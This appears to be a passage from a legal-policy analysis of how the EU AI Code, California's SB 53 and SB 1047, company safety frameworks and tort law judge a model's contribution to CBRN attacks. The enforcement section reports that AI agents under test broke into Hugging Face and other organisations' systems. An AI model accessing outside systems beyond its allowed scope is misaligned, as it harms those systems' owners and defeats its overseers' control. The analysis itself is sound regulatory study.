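The Code lets a company do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, so it normally uses one of its own earlier models, and a rival's closed model would seldom qualify.

The new model has to pass three tests:

1. The company foresees no materially different risk scenario.
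2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If the model passes, the company can skip outside evaluation and some later reporting, but it must still do its own assessment. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones to release together. Once the developer has shown that the largest is safe and given the others similar safeguards, repeating every test on the smaller models would waste time.

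This comparison can produce a very different result from the counterfactual baseline. Suppose a group's chance of success is 1 per cent without any frontier model and 4 per cent with either the company's older model or its new one.

*compared with a world without the model: 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points*

*compared with the reference model: 4 − 4 = 0 points*

The first calculation assumes that the attacker has no other frontier model. The second measures only the risk that the new release adds, which can be zero even if both models are dangerous. The second calculation's usefulness therefore depends on someone having checked the older model properly. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the chapter was published is exempt if the company has no other reasonable grounds to believe its risk is unacceptable.

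Small increases could also accumulate if each new model became the reference for the next. SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting other models as public sources. The Code does not expressly prohibit such a chain. Its main protection is that each new reference model must itself be found to pose acceptable risk, and fixed tiers would eventually reveal the increase.

The Code uses a different baseline for theft. A company doesn't have to follow its security commitments for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Like the exemption in the repealed American export control on model weights, this one widens whenever someone publishes a better open model.

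### What SB 53 has and the EU text lacks

The EU rules have no casualty threshold, no exclusion for public information and no causation test like SB 53's "materially contribute". The table applies both sets of rules to five cases. Unless otherwise noted, the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, it gives expert-level help, and the foreseeable attack would kill more than 50 people.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Act and Code |
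|---|---|---|
| The attack would injure 30 people and kill nobody | Not covered | Arguable: the harm may be too small to be systemic |
| The model repeats textbook facts that a novice would never have found | Probably excluded | Covered if the barrier falls significantly |
| The model makes a capable group's attack ten times as deadly | Covered | Covered |
| A legitimate laboratory follows the model's advice and accidentally releases a pathogen | Outside the weapons clause | Covered |
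| The model used 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |

The EU rules set no casualty threshold, so they don't separate an attack with 50 victims from one with 51, but a provider can't be sure how small an attack can be and still count as a systemic risk. The duty to report incidents applies at a much lower level of harm. A company that signs the Code has 10 days to report a death once it learns that its model was involved and that this involvement led to the death "directly or indirectly".

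Public information still matters in the EU, because a provider can argue that a barrier was already low. Under SB 53, a company may leave an excluded risk out of its transparency report, but the Code requires it to assess CBRN risk anyway. Its claim that the information was already public therefore becomes part of a justification that the AI Office can read and dispute.

Like Biden's order, the Code has no causation test, which makes it easier to apply before a model is released. The Code's term "enabling" is causal and similar to SB 1047's "materially enabled", but the Commission can enforce the duty to assess and mitigate risk even if no attack happens.

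### The dispute over "significantly"

Neither the Act nor the Code defines "significantly", so developers can make the same complaint they made about "materially" in California. Two companies could reach different conclusions from identical test results. If one sets its highest tier at 30 per cent of the stand-in tasks and the other at 60 per cent, a model that scores 45 per cent exceeds only the first company's limit. A broad reading of the word could also burden companies whose models pose little danger.

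It is unclear whether a change must be large in percentage points or relative to the starting chance. These two measures gave opposite results for the attackers compared earlier. The Code instructs readers to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. That favours counting the well-equipped group whose chance rises from 60 to 95 per cent, although the but-for test would exclude it. A tenfold rise from a tiny chance might also count if the attack were severe enough.

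The drafters gave several reasons for keeping the wording flexible. Samwald and colleagues describe the best methods for ensuring safety as an "evolving challenge" and note that the scientific data may not yet allow a complete assessment of some risks. They also argue that, because AI develops so quickly, the Code will remain useful only if people interpret it according to its purpose. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already replaced fixed performance indicators with reporting duties.

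These reasons justify leaving a number out of the Code, but not leaving each company to choose its own number indefinitely. The terms can be more precise. A safety framework template by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sets its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks partly by whether the model costs no more than human experts doing the same work. A tier for weapons could similarly compare using the model with hiring a specialist. The AI Office could publish minimum tiers as evidence accumulates, and the drafters wanted regular reviews, for instance every two years.

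Civil-society groups are more worried about who checks the companies' answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and others object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems the more serious objection, because an undefined word does less harm if a capable regulator can question how a company has used it. The drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 staff.

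### Signing the Code and complying without it

Following the Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the mandatory duties in Article 55, though the text says it is not "conclusive evidence". The Commission could therefore find that a company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk even if it had set its tiers where the Code allowed.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI agreed to sign only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers weapons.

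Under Article 55, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. It doesn't have to use tiers or reference models, but it must assess and reduce the risk in some other convincing way. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so the Code's weapons entry will probably influence how officials judge providers that rejected the Code.

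### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

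The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents some providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

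The next requests came after models under test attacked outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. By mid-October the AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Office had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

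In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on the 6th. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said information requests were the first step and formal investigations could follow. In late November, Uuk reported that the Commission was still gathering information.

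None of these publicly known incidents involved CBRN weapons, so the Commission has yet to show how it would apply "significantly lowering the barriers". But they have raised the question of whether the Act covers a model before release, which also matters for weapons. Some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

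That answer would not clearly cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a chemical attack, since the model would never have left the company. SB 53 is clearer because its definition includes risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use". Companies that sign the Code promise to assess risks during development, but the Commission might struggle to enforce that promise if a court decided that the Act applies only once a model is on the market.

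## Judging a model's contribution before release

Before a model is released, there is no attack to investigate, so someone must judge from test results whether the model could materially contribute to one. SB 53 assigns that judgment to large developers, which set their own capability thresholds. Nothing in AGORA's copy of the law requires an official to approve those thresholds, and the state's yearly review of definitions does not cover "catastrophic risk", so company documents largely determine what the vague words in that definition mean in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies and found that capability thresholds were a common element.

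### The weapons thresholds of three companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate legal document. OpenAI published its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), on 28 May. Its middle weapons tier repeats the voluntary policy's "High" threshold, which the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a statement of best practice. According to a footnote, the older policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to other documents. Google appears to have only one document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

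The table uses Anthropic's voluntary policy, because the company judges new models against its thresholds.

| Threshold | Reference actor | Baseline | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
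| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert, or no human at all | None stated | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological one |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and use them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
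| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

All three companies specify the reference actor that SB 53 lacks, but none puts a number on the degree of help. They mostly replace "materially" with "meaningful" or "significantly". Google's wording has the clearest structure, because expected harm combines the chance of an attack with its size, but it doesn't define "severe". Google also has a lower threshold for "significant" harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research group GovAI, objects that the framework never explains how the two differ.

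Google's baseline is the closest to SB 53's exclusion, under which foundation models don't count as public sources. OpenAI compares its models with tools available in 2021, so its baseline also doesn't rise with each new chatbot. That may be stricter than the law, since a paper published in 2024 is public information but not a tool available in 2021. However, when Google later decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. A competitor's weaker safeguards can therefore make a Google release look safer, which SB 53 permits.

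None of these thresholds clearly applies if the imaginary consultant described earlier helps a team of specialists make a known chemical weapon. OpenAI's tier 2 concerns novices, and its tier 3 requires a new threat or full automation. Anthropic's thresholds cover novel weapons or people with basic training, and Google's covers attackers with modest resources. SB 53's definition could still cover the case if the weapon might kill more than 50 people.

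The thresholds also differ in the size of the harm. OpenAI's framework refers to more than 50 "fatalities", so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet SB 53's figure but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI introduces its figure with "including", so the framework may cover other severe harm. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is far higher because it covers weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

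### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Thresholds based on what novices can do need evidence from novices. Hong and colleagues reported the most direct test in February 2026, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

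If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people. These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

A later statistical model, which estimated success on a typical task instead of the whole sequence, put the AI group's rate at about 1.4 times the other group's. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The earlier formula for the share of successes owed to a model can be rewritten as one minus one divided by this ratio:

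*best estimate: 1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 29 per cent*

*top of the range: 1 − 1/2.62 ≈ 62 per cent*

At the bottom of the range, the model lowers the success rate, so it makes no net contribution. The best estimate would fail a but-for test, which requires more than half, but would probably satisfy a reading of "materially contribute" that requires only a more than trivial contribution. The top of the range would satisfy both. The trial therefore doesn't settle the question under either reading.

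A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence against large uplift to novices from the models tested, but not as evidence about specialists or about a much more capable model released a year later. The results also don't show whether the models' advice was "expert-level", because a novice can receive excellent advice and still ruin the experiment. The trial is therefore relevant to the contribution part of SB 53's definition, and much less to the quality of the help.

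The tasks also stopped well short of an attack. Hypothetically, if a ratio of 1.4 held for each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7, but the trial found no such gain for the full sequence.

### Uplift that stays below a threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on new models and their test results, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its highest threshold, which covers novel weapons.

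These findings are compatible because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its specialists. For example, a model could double a well-funded team's chance of developing a new weapon from 5 to 10 per cent, even if the team still needed a world-leading specialist for one stage.

Anthropic changed the threshold's wording only two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the older text concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, dated 26 May, the test was whether the model could substitute for world-leading expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may well express what the company had meant all along, but the new test looks harder to meet.

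A model that crosses Anthropic's lower threshold can still be sold with protections such as filters that block dangerous requests. *CB Threat Models*, an outside digest, reports that the earlier Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold and could save even experts substantial time.

Under SB 53, significant help to well-resourced attackers would probably count as "expert-level assistance", and a chemical or biological weapon could easily harm more than 50 people. The remaining question would be how much risk the safeguards leave. A finding that Mythos 5 is below the novel-weapons threshold isn't enough to settle this, because a weapon could be far less deadly than COVID-19 and still kill 500 people.

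### From excluding a danger to describing it honestly

California first considered a much heavier burden of proof. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version of SB 1047 required a developer to determine, before training a covered model, whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, and certify the determination under penalty of perjury.

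A developer that couldn't rule out the danger could still train the model, but it needed safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down, and had to test the model after training. The bill also protected a developer that made an honest mistake, if it reported the mistake within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much this burden matters. The range reached 2.62, so a developer with only those results couldn't have excluded a doubling of novices' success on a typical task. Under SB 53, the developer can publish them, explain that they are inconclusive and release the model. OpenAI's framework comes closer to the older approach in one respect, because the company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

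SB 53 instead relies on a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could cover claims in a voluntary policy or a system card, as well as in the framework the law requires. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban binds every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

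After an inconclusive trial, a company could accurately write "the trial found no significant difference". Writing "our model gives novices no help" would claim more than the trial could show, although the company might still argue that the claim was reasonable. Broader conclusions are harder to challenge. For example, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a single bad test result wouldn't prove that its published conclusion was false.

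The company's own evaluators are best placed to notice a misleading statement. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report to the attorney general what they have "reasonable cause" to believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must keep the removed material for five years. In a lawsuit, the attorney general could seek that material and compare it with the company's public statements.

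### Audits of compliance

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties under the law, including those for false statements, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

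The auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe each deviation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit should catch a company that promised to test its model with novices and didn't, but probably not one that never promised to. For example, a developer could limit its weapons threshold to new pathogens, test for that risk conscientiously and receive a clean report, even if its model was very good at helping people make known pathogens.

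Auditors can do little more than check procedure until someone writes a standard for them to apply. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes starting with yearly audits of procedure under a new oversight body. Once that body has identified suitable standards, auditors could check compliance with them.

### The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act would have licensed verification organisations look beyond paperwork, at least for the very largest developers, and weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its remaining catastrophic risk. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

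Suppose two models each carry a risk of 10 expected deaths a year after safeguards. The first should save 1,000 lives by speeding up drug research, so it passes easily. The second mainly helps offices write reports faster, so the verifier has to decide how many hours of saved office work are worth 10 lives. The same contribution to weapons harm could therefore be acceptable in one model but not in a less useful one.

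Weighing a model's total benefits against its total harms is a defensible way to decide whether a product should exist, but a poor way to decide whether its maker has been careful enough. A model expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 10 deaths would pass this test even if its developer left out a cheap filter that would cut the expected deaths to 1. A negligence court would ask whether the filter was worth its cost. SB 1047's final text also required reasonable care, so it could have covered the developer's failure to add the filter. Congress could fix the test by also requiring developers to adopt any safeguard whose benefits exceed its costs.

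Benefits also need a counterfactual baseline. If a rival's model would have led to the same drugs a month later, the new model's added benefit is the lives saved in that month. A verifier that compared the full benefit with only the *added* risk would favour release whenever two companies built similar models. The verifier may also feel pressure to be generous because the developer hires it. To address this, the bill requires verifiers to be licensed and Congress's audit office to report each year on whether they are independent of the AI industry.

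### Company thresholds or fixed ones

Developers have good reasons to want flexibility. Anthropic argues for lightweight standards that can change as best practices emerge, and acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which criticises a proposed federal framework, also finds no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability. If a legislature fixed a test score today, the next model might reach it without being dangerous, or a dangerous model might fall below it.

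An exact public list of worrying capabilities could help attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had set the thresholds in an earlier version of its policy. The company did keep a list of specific CBRN capabilities of concern, but shared it only with selected organisations. Government specialists could review such a list without publishing it.

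However, a company that sets its own threshold decides when its product needs expensive safeguards or a delayed release. It can also reword the threshold as its models approach it. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its legally required framework within 30 days, but the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.

The companies accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that representative government, not "private companies acting alone", should decide how society manages frontier risks. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it prefers that outside bodies judge whether safety arguments are adequate. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports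 that the company has also called for mandatory testing. Both companies may expect to influence the rules, but their proposals would leave them with less control than SB 53 does.

Fixed rules are easier to justify for the question developers must answer than for a passing score. A legislature could specify the kinds of attacker to consider and a baseline without generative AI, and require developers to publish the uncertainty in their results. Scientists could keep improving the tests, and outsiders could compare two companies' answers.

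Even a numerical threshold would need a rule about uncertainty. If a law covered any model that at least doubled novices' success, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not settle whether the model it tested was covered, because the best estimate was 1.4 times the success rate without the model, but the top of the range was above 2. The law would have to specify whether a developer must show that its model is probably below the threshold or reasonably rule out that it is above it. The second rule seems more sensible for models that might help kill thousands of people, but it would require much larger trials or lead developers to add safeguards without waiting for proof.

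## Proving a model's contribution after an attack

Tests before release measure how much a model helps groups of people, but a lawsuit after an attack concerns one attacker. Suppose a man releases a toxic chemical in a hall and kills 60 people. Police learn that he had consulted a chatbot for months, and the victims' families sue its developer. The families have to show which model he used, what it told him, that he followed its advice, and that he would probably have failed without that advice. They also have to answer the developer's defence that the man's own crime caused the deaths.

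### Identifying the model and recovering the conversations

The families can most easily prove the model's contribution if the man had a paid account in his own name. The developer then has payment records and perhaps full transcripts. Police can get these with a warrant, and the families can demand them through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. If he ran an open model on his own computer, no company has a record of what he asked, and the case could fail for lack of evidence if he wiped the hard drive.

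A company may also have deleted its transcripts. OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to preserve such chats for a copyright case, but that obligation ended in September. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers published documents but not conversations. SB 1047 would have helped the families more. Its final text in AGORA would have required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms resulting from a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to that model.

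In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators reported that records from an AI chat application, which they didn't name, showed him researching explosives. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials, but Park died in custody in June, so no trial tested the evidence. The FBI said Park had a bomb recipe of his own, so the chat records don't establish that Bartkus needed the application's help.

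In January, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police released questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal acts. Tort law has no formal exclusion for public information, but the information's availability elsewhere would help a developer argue that the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model.

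### From the model's answer to the attack

A transcript proves what the model wrote, but not that the attacker followed it. The best evidence that he did is a distinctive detail. If the model's plan contained an unusual choice or a mistake, and the attacker's notes contain the same one, he probably copied it. Timing can also help, for instance if he failed for six weeks, described the problem to the model and succeeded two days later.

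The families then have to reconstruct what he could have done alone. They need evidence about his training, search history, books and any accomplices. They also need the version of the model he used, which the developer may have retired. Experts could ask people with a similar background to attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without that version, but this would again give a group average.

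In a negligence suit, the families have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. Suppose the developer carelessly left out a filter. The man's chance of success would have been 2 per cent with no model and 3.5 per cent with a filtered model, which would still have answered his innocent-looking questions. With the model he used, it was 5 per cent.

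*share owed to the model: (5 − 2) / 5 = 60 per cent*

*share owed to the missing filter: (5 − 3.5) / 5 = 30 per cent*

The harm probably wouldn't have occurred without the model, but the missing filter probably wouldn't have prevented it, so the negligence claim fails. The families would have a stronger claim under strict liability, which makes defendants pay for harm from abnormally dangerous activities even if they were careful. The families could then compare the attack with what would have happened if the developer had never released the model.

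### Why raising the chance by half may not be enough

The families have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. This can be hard, as it is for the first group in the earlier example of two attackers. The model raised that group's chance of success by half, from 2 to 3 per cent, but accounted for only a third of the group's successful attacks. Without further evidence, a claim over any one of those attacks fails.

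American courts have applied this reasoning to medicines. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that their statistics had to show the drug more than doubled the risk. The judges added that a smaller increase might be enough if combined with evidence about the particular plaintiff.

The same combination could help after an attack. In the first group, 100 of every 300 successful attacks needed the model. Suppose the transcripts from one attack show that the attacker was stuck until the model found his mistake, and that transcripts show this in 80 per cent of the attacks that needed the model and 20 per cent of the others.

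*cases with such a record: 80 that needed the model, 40 that did not*

*probability that this attack needed it: 80 / 120 = 67 per cent*

The claim now passes, so a good transcript can matter more than a large study of uplift. A company that deletes its transcripts may destroy the families' best evidence.

### Doctrines that ease the burden of proof

Courts sometimes relax the ordinary rule when it would defeat too many deserving claims. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards their companion, Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. This doctrine, called alternative liability, would suit an attack in which two careless developers' chatbots gave the same vital answer and nobody could tell which one the attacker followed. But Summers knew that one of the hunters had shot him, while the families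 may not know whether the attacker needed either chatbot.

Market-share liability goes further by making each company pay in proportion to its share of the market. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but they couldn't identify which of the many companies selling it had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each company on this basis. The rule fits AI models badly because they differ in ability and safeguards. A developer with 60 per cent of customers and excellent filters could owe more than a small rival whose model helped anyone who asked.

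The third approach compensates for an increased risk. *Fairchild*, the British asbestos case, treated a material increase in risk as enough to establish causation. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent. If courts applied this approach to attacks, a developer whose model raised the chance of success by half would pay a third of the damages from each successful attack. Over 30 equally harmful attacks, it would pay the same total as if it had paid in full for the 10 its model made possible. Under the ordinary test, it might pay nothing.

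That would give developers a sensible incentive, but it would also make them pay for attacks their models didn't affect. Courts have mostly confined the lost-chance rule to medicine, where a doctor has undertaken to protect a particular patient's chances. A California appeals court rejected the rule even in a medical case, *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

A less famous California case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. If a statute required developers to keep records of dangerous conversations and a company didn't keep them, a court could similarly make the company prove that its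 violation hadn't contributed to the attack. The argument for shifting the burden is much weaker without such a statute.

### The attacker's crime as a superseding cause

Even if the families prove that the attack could not have happened without the model, the developer can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. This defence succeeded in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court dismissed claims against a fertiliser manufacturer because the company could not have foreseen such an attack.

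The defence that a criminal's act broke the causal chain is weaker when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In the 1980s the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, received security reports warning of a possible bombing in its public car park. After a bomb there killed six people in 1993, a jury found the Port Authority 68 per cent responsible and the bombers 32 per cent. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had immunity as a government body, not because the bombers had broken the causal chain.

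AI developers now write similar warnings about their own products. A developer will find it hard to call a chemical attack unforeseeable if its own framework lists such attacks as a risk or its test report says the model is helpful to attackers. New York's legislature tried to settle the issue in the first version of the RAISE Act by setting special conditions for an intervening human actor, but the amended act only preserves the developer's right to blame someone else.

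### Suits over suicide and killing

Families have begun to sue AI developers over individual deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for her design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered causation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, relying on long chat transcripts. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use.

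A suit filed in December 2025 is closer to a weapons case because it concerns the death of someone other than the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. The estate says it had to rely partly on conversations he had posted online because OpenAI refused to hand over his complete chat history. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a May 2026 Transformer newsletter, describes another suit, in which the family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on firearms and timing.

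None of these suits involves a CBRN weapon, but they show that detailed transcripts can survive and that the families' access to them may depend on the company they are suing.

### Three legal routes

The families' suit is one way to bring a developer to court. SB 1047 would have added another by letting California's attorney general sue over a violation of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic requested an amendment that let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings considered this the most significant amendment to the bill and said it greatly reduced the bill's protective power.

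The final text in AGORA is broader than that description. Only the main civil penalty required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and a single injury could count as harm, far below the threshold for critical harm. The text listed injunctions separately, without that condition, so the attorney general could arguably have asked a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, a developer could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation, plus any damages. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to users.

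Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for making a misleading statement or failing to follow its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. The model's contribution matters only when the penalty is for failing to report an attack. The attorney general would then have to show that the attack was reportable, which depends on that contribution.

| Route | Who sues | Must anyone be hurt? | What the plaintiff must prove about causation |
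|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, main civil penalty | Attorney general | Yes, unless the violation poses an imminent threat | The violation caused the harm |
| SB 53 penalty | Attorney general | No | Nothing, except when the violation is a failure to report harm |
| Ordinary tort suit | Victims or their families | Yes | The developer's carelessness or defective product caused the harm |

Illinois, like California and New York, leaves enforcement of its law to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the three laws don't replace ordinary tort claims, and a violation could help victims' families prove those claims. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A developer's failure to close a suspicious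 account, after promising to do so in its framework, might cause an attack, though a misleading transparency report rarely would.

Other bills would make private suits easier. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals sue developers under a new federal cause of action, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, as introduced, would set rules for suits over defective design and inadequate warnings. It would also treat a company that deploys an AI system and substantially changes it as the system's developer.

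### Reporting an incident within days

A court can take years to decide whether a model contributed to an attack, but the developer may have to decide within days. SB 53's list of reportable incidents includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same words. Because the definition of catastrophic risk requires a material contribution, the developer must judge its own contribution to an attack before it can tell whether it has to report it.

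The report must also explain why the incident qualifies. A developer that files one comes close to admitting that the attack was foreseeable and that its model gave expert-level help. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, but that wouldn't necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit.

State deadlines for reporting an incident start at different times. Suppose the attack happens on 1 March, an employee reads the attacker's conversations with the model on 5 March, and a laboratory confirms on 1 June that he followed the model's advice. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the conversations support that belief, the deadline is 8 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which would make the deadline 20 March if reading the conversations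 counts as discovery. A cautious lawyer could argue that the company discovered the incident only on 1 June, which would move the deadline to 16 June. Illinois also has a 72-hour limit, and reports there go to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

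California and New York give developers some protection against a hasty judgement by letting them amend a report when they learn more. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that New York's governor also wanted to let developers qualify their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did.

A better trigger for reporting would not require a conclusion about causation. SB 1047 covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft or malicious use of a model's weights. Under federal medical device rules, which are a closer model, manufacturers have 30 days to report a death if information reasonably suggests that their device "may have caused or contributed to" it, and a report is not an admission. An AI law with the same wording would give officials earlier warning and developers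 less reason to delay.

### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

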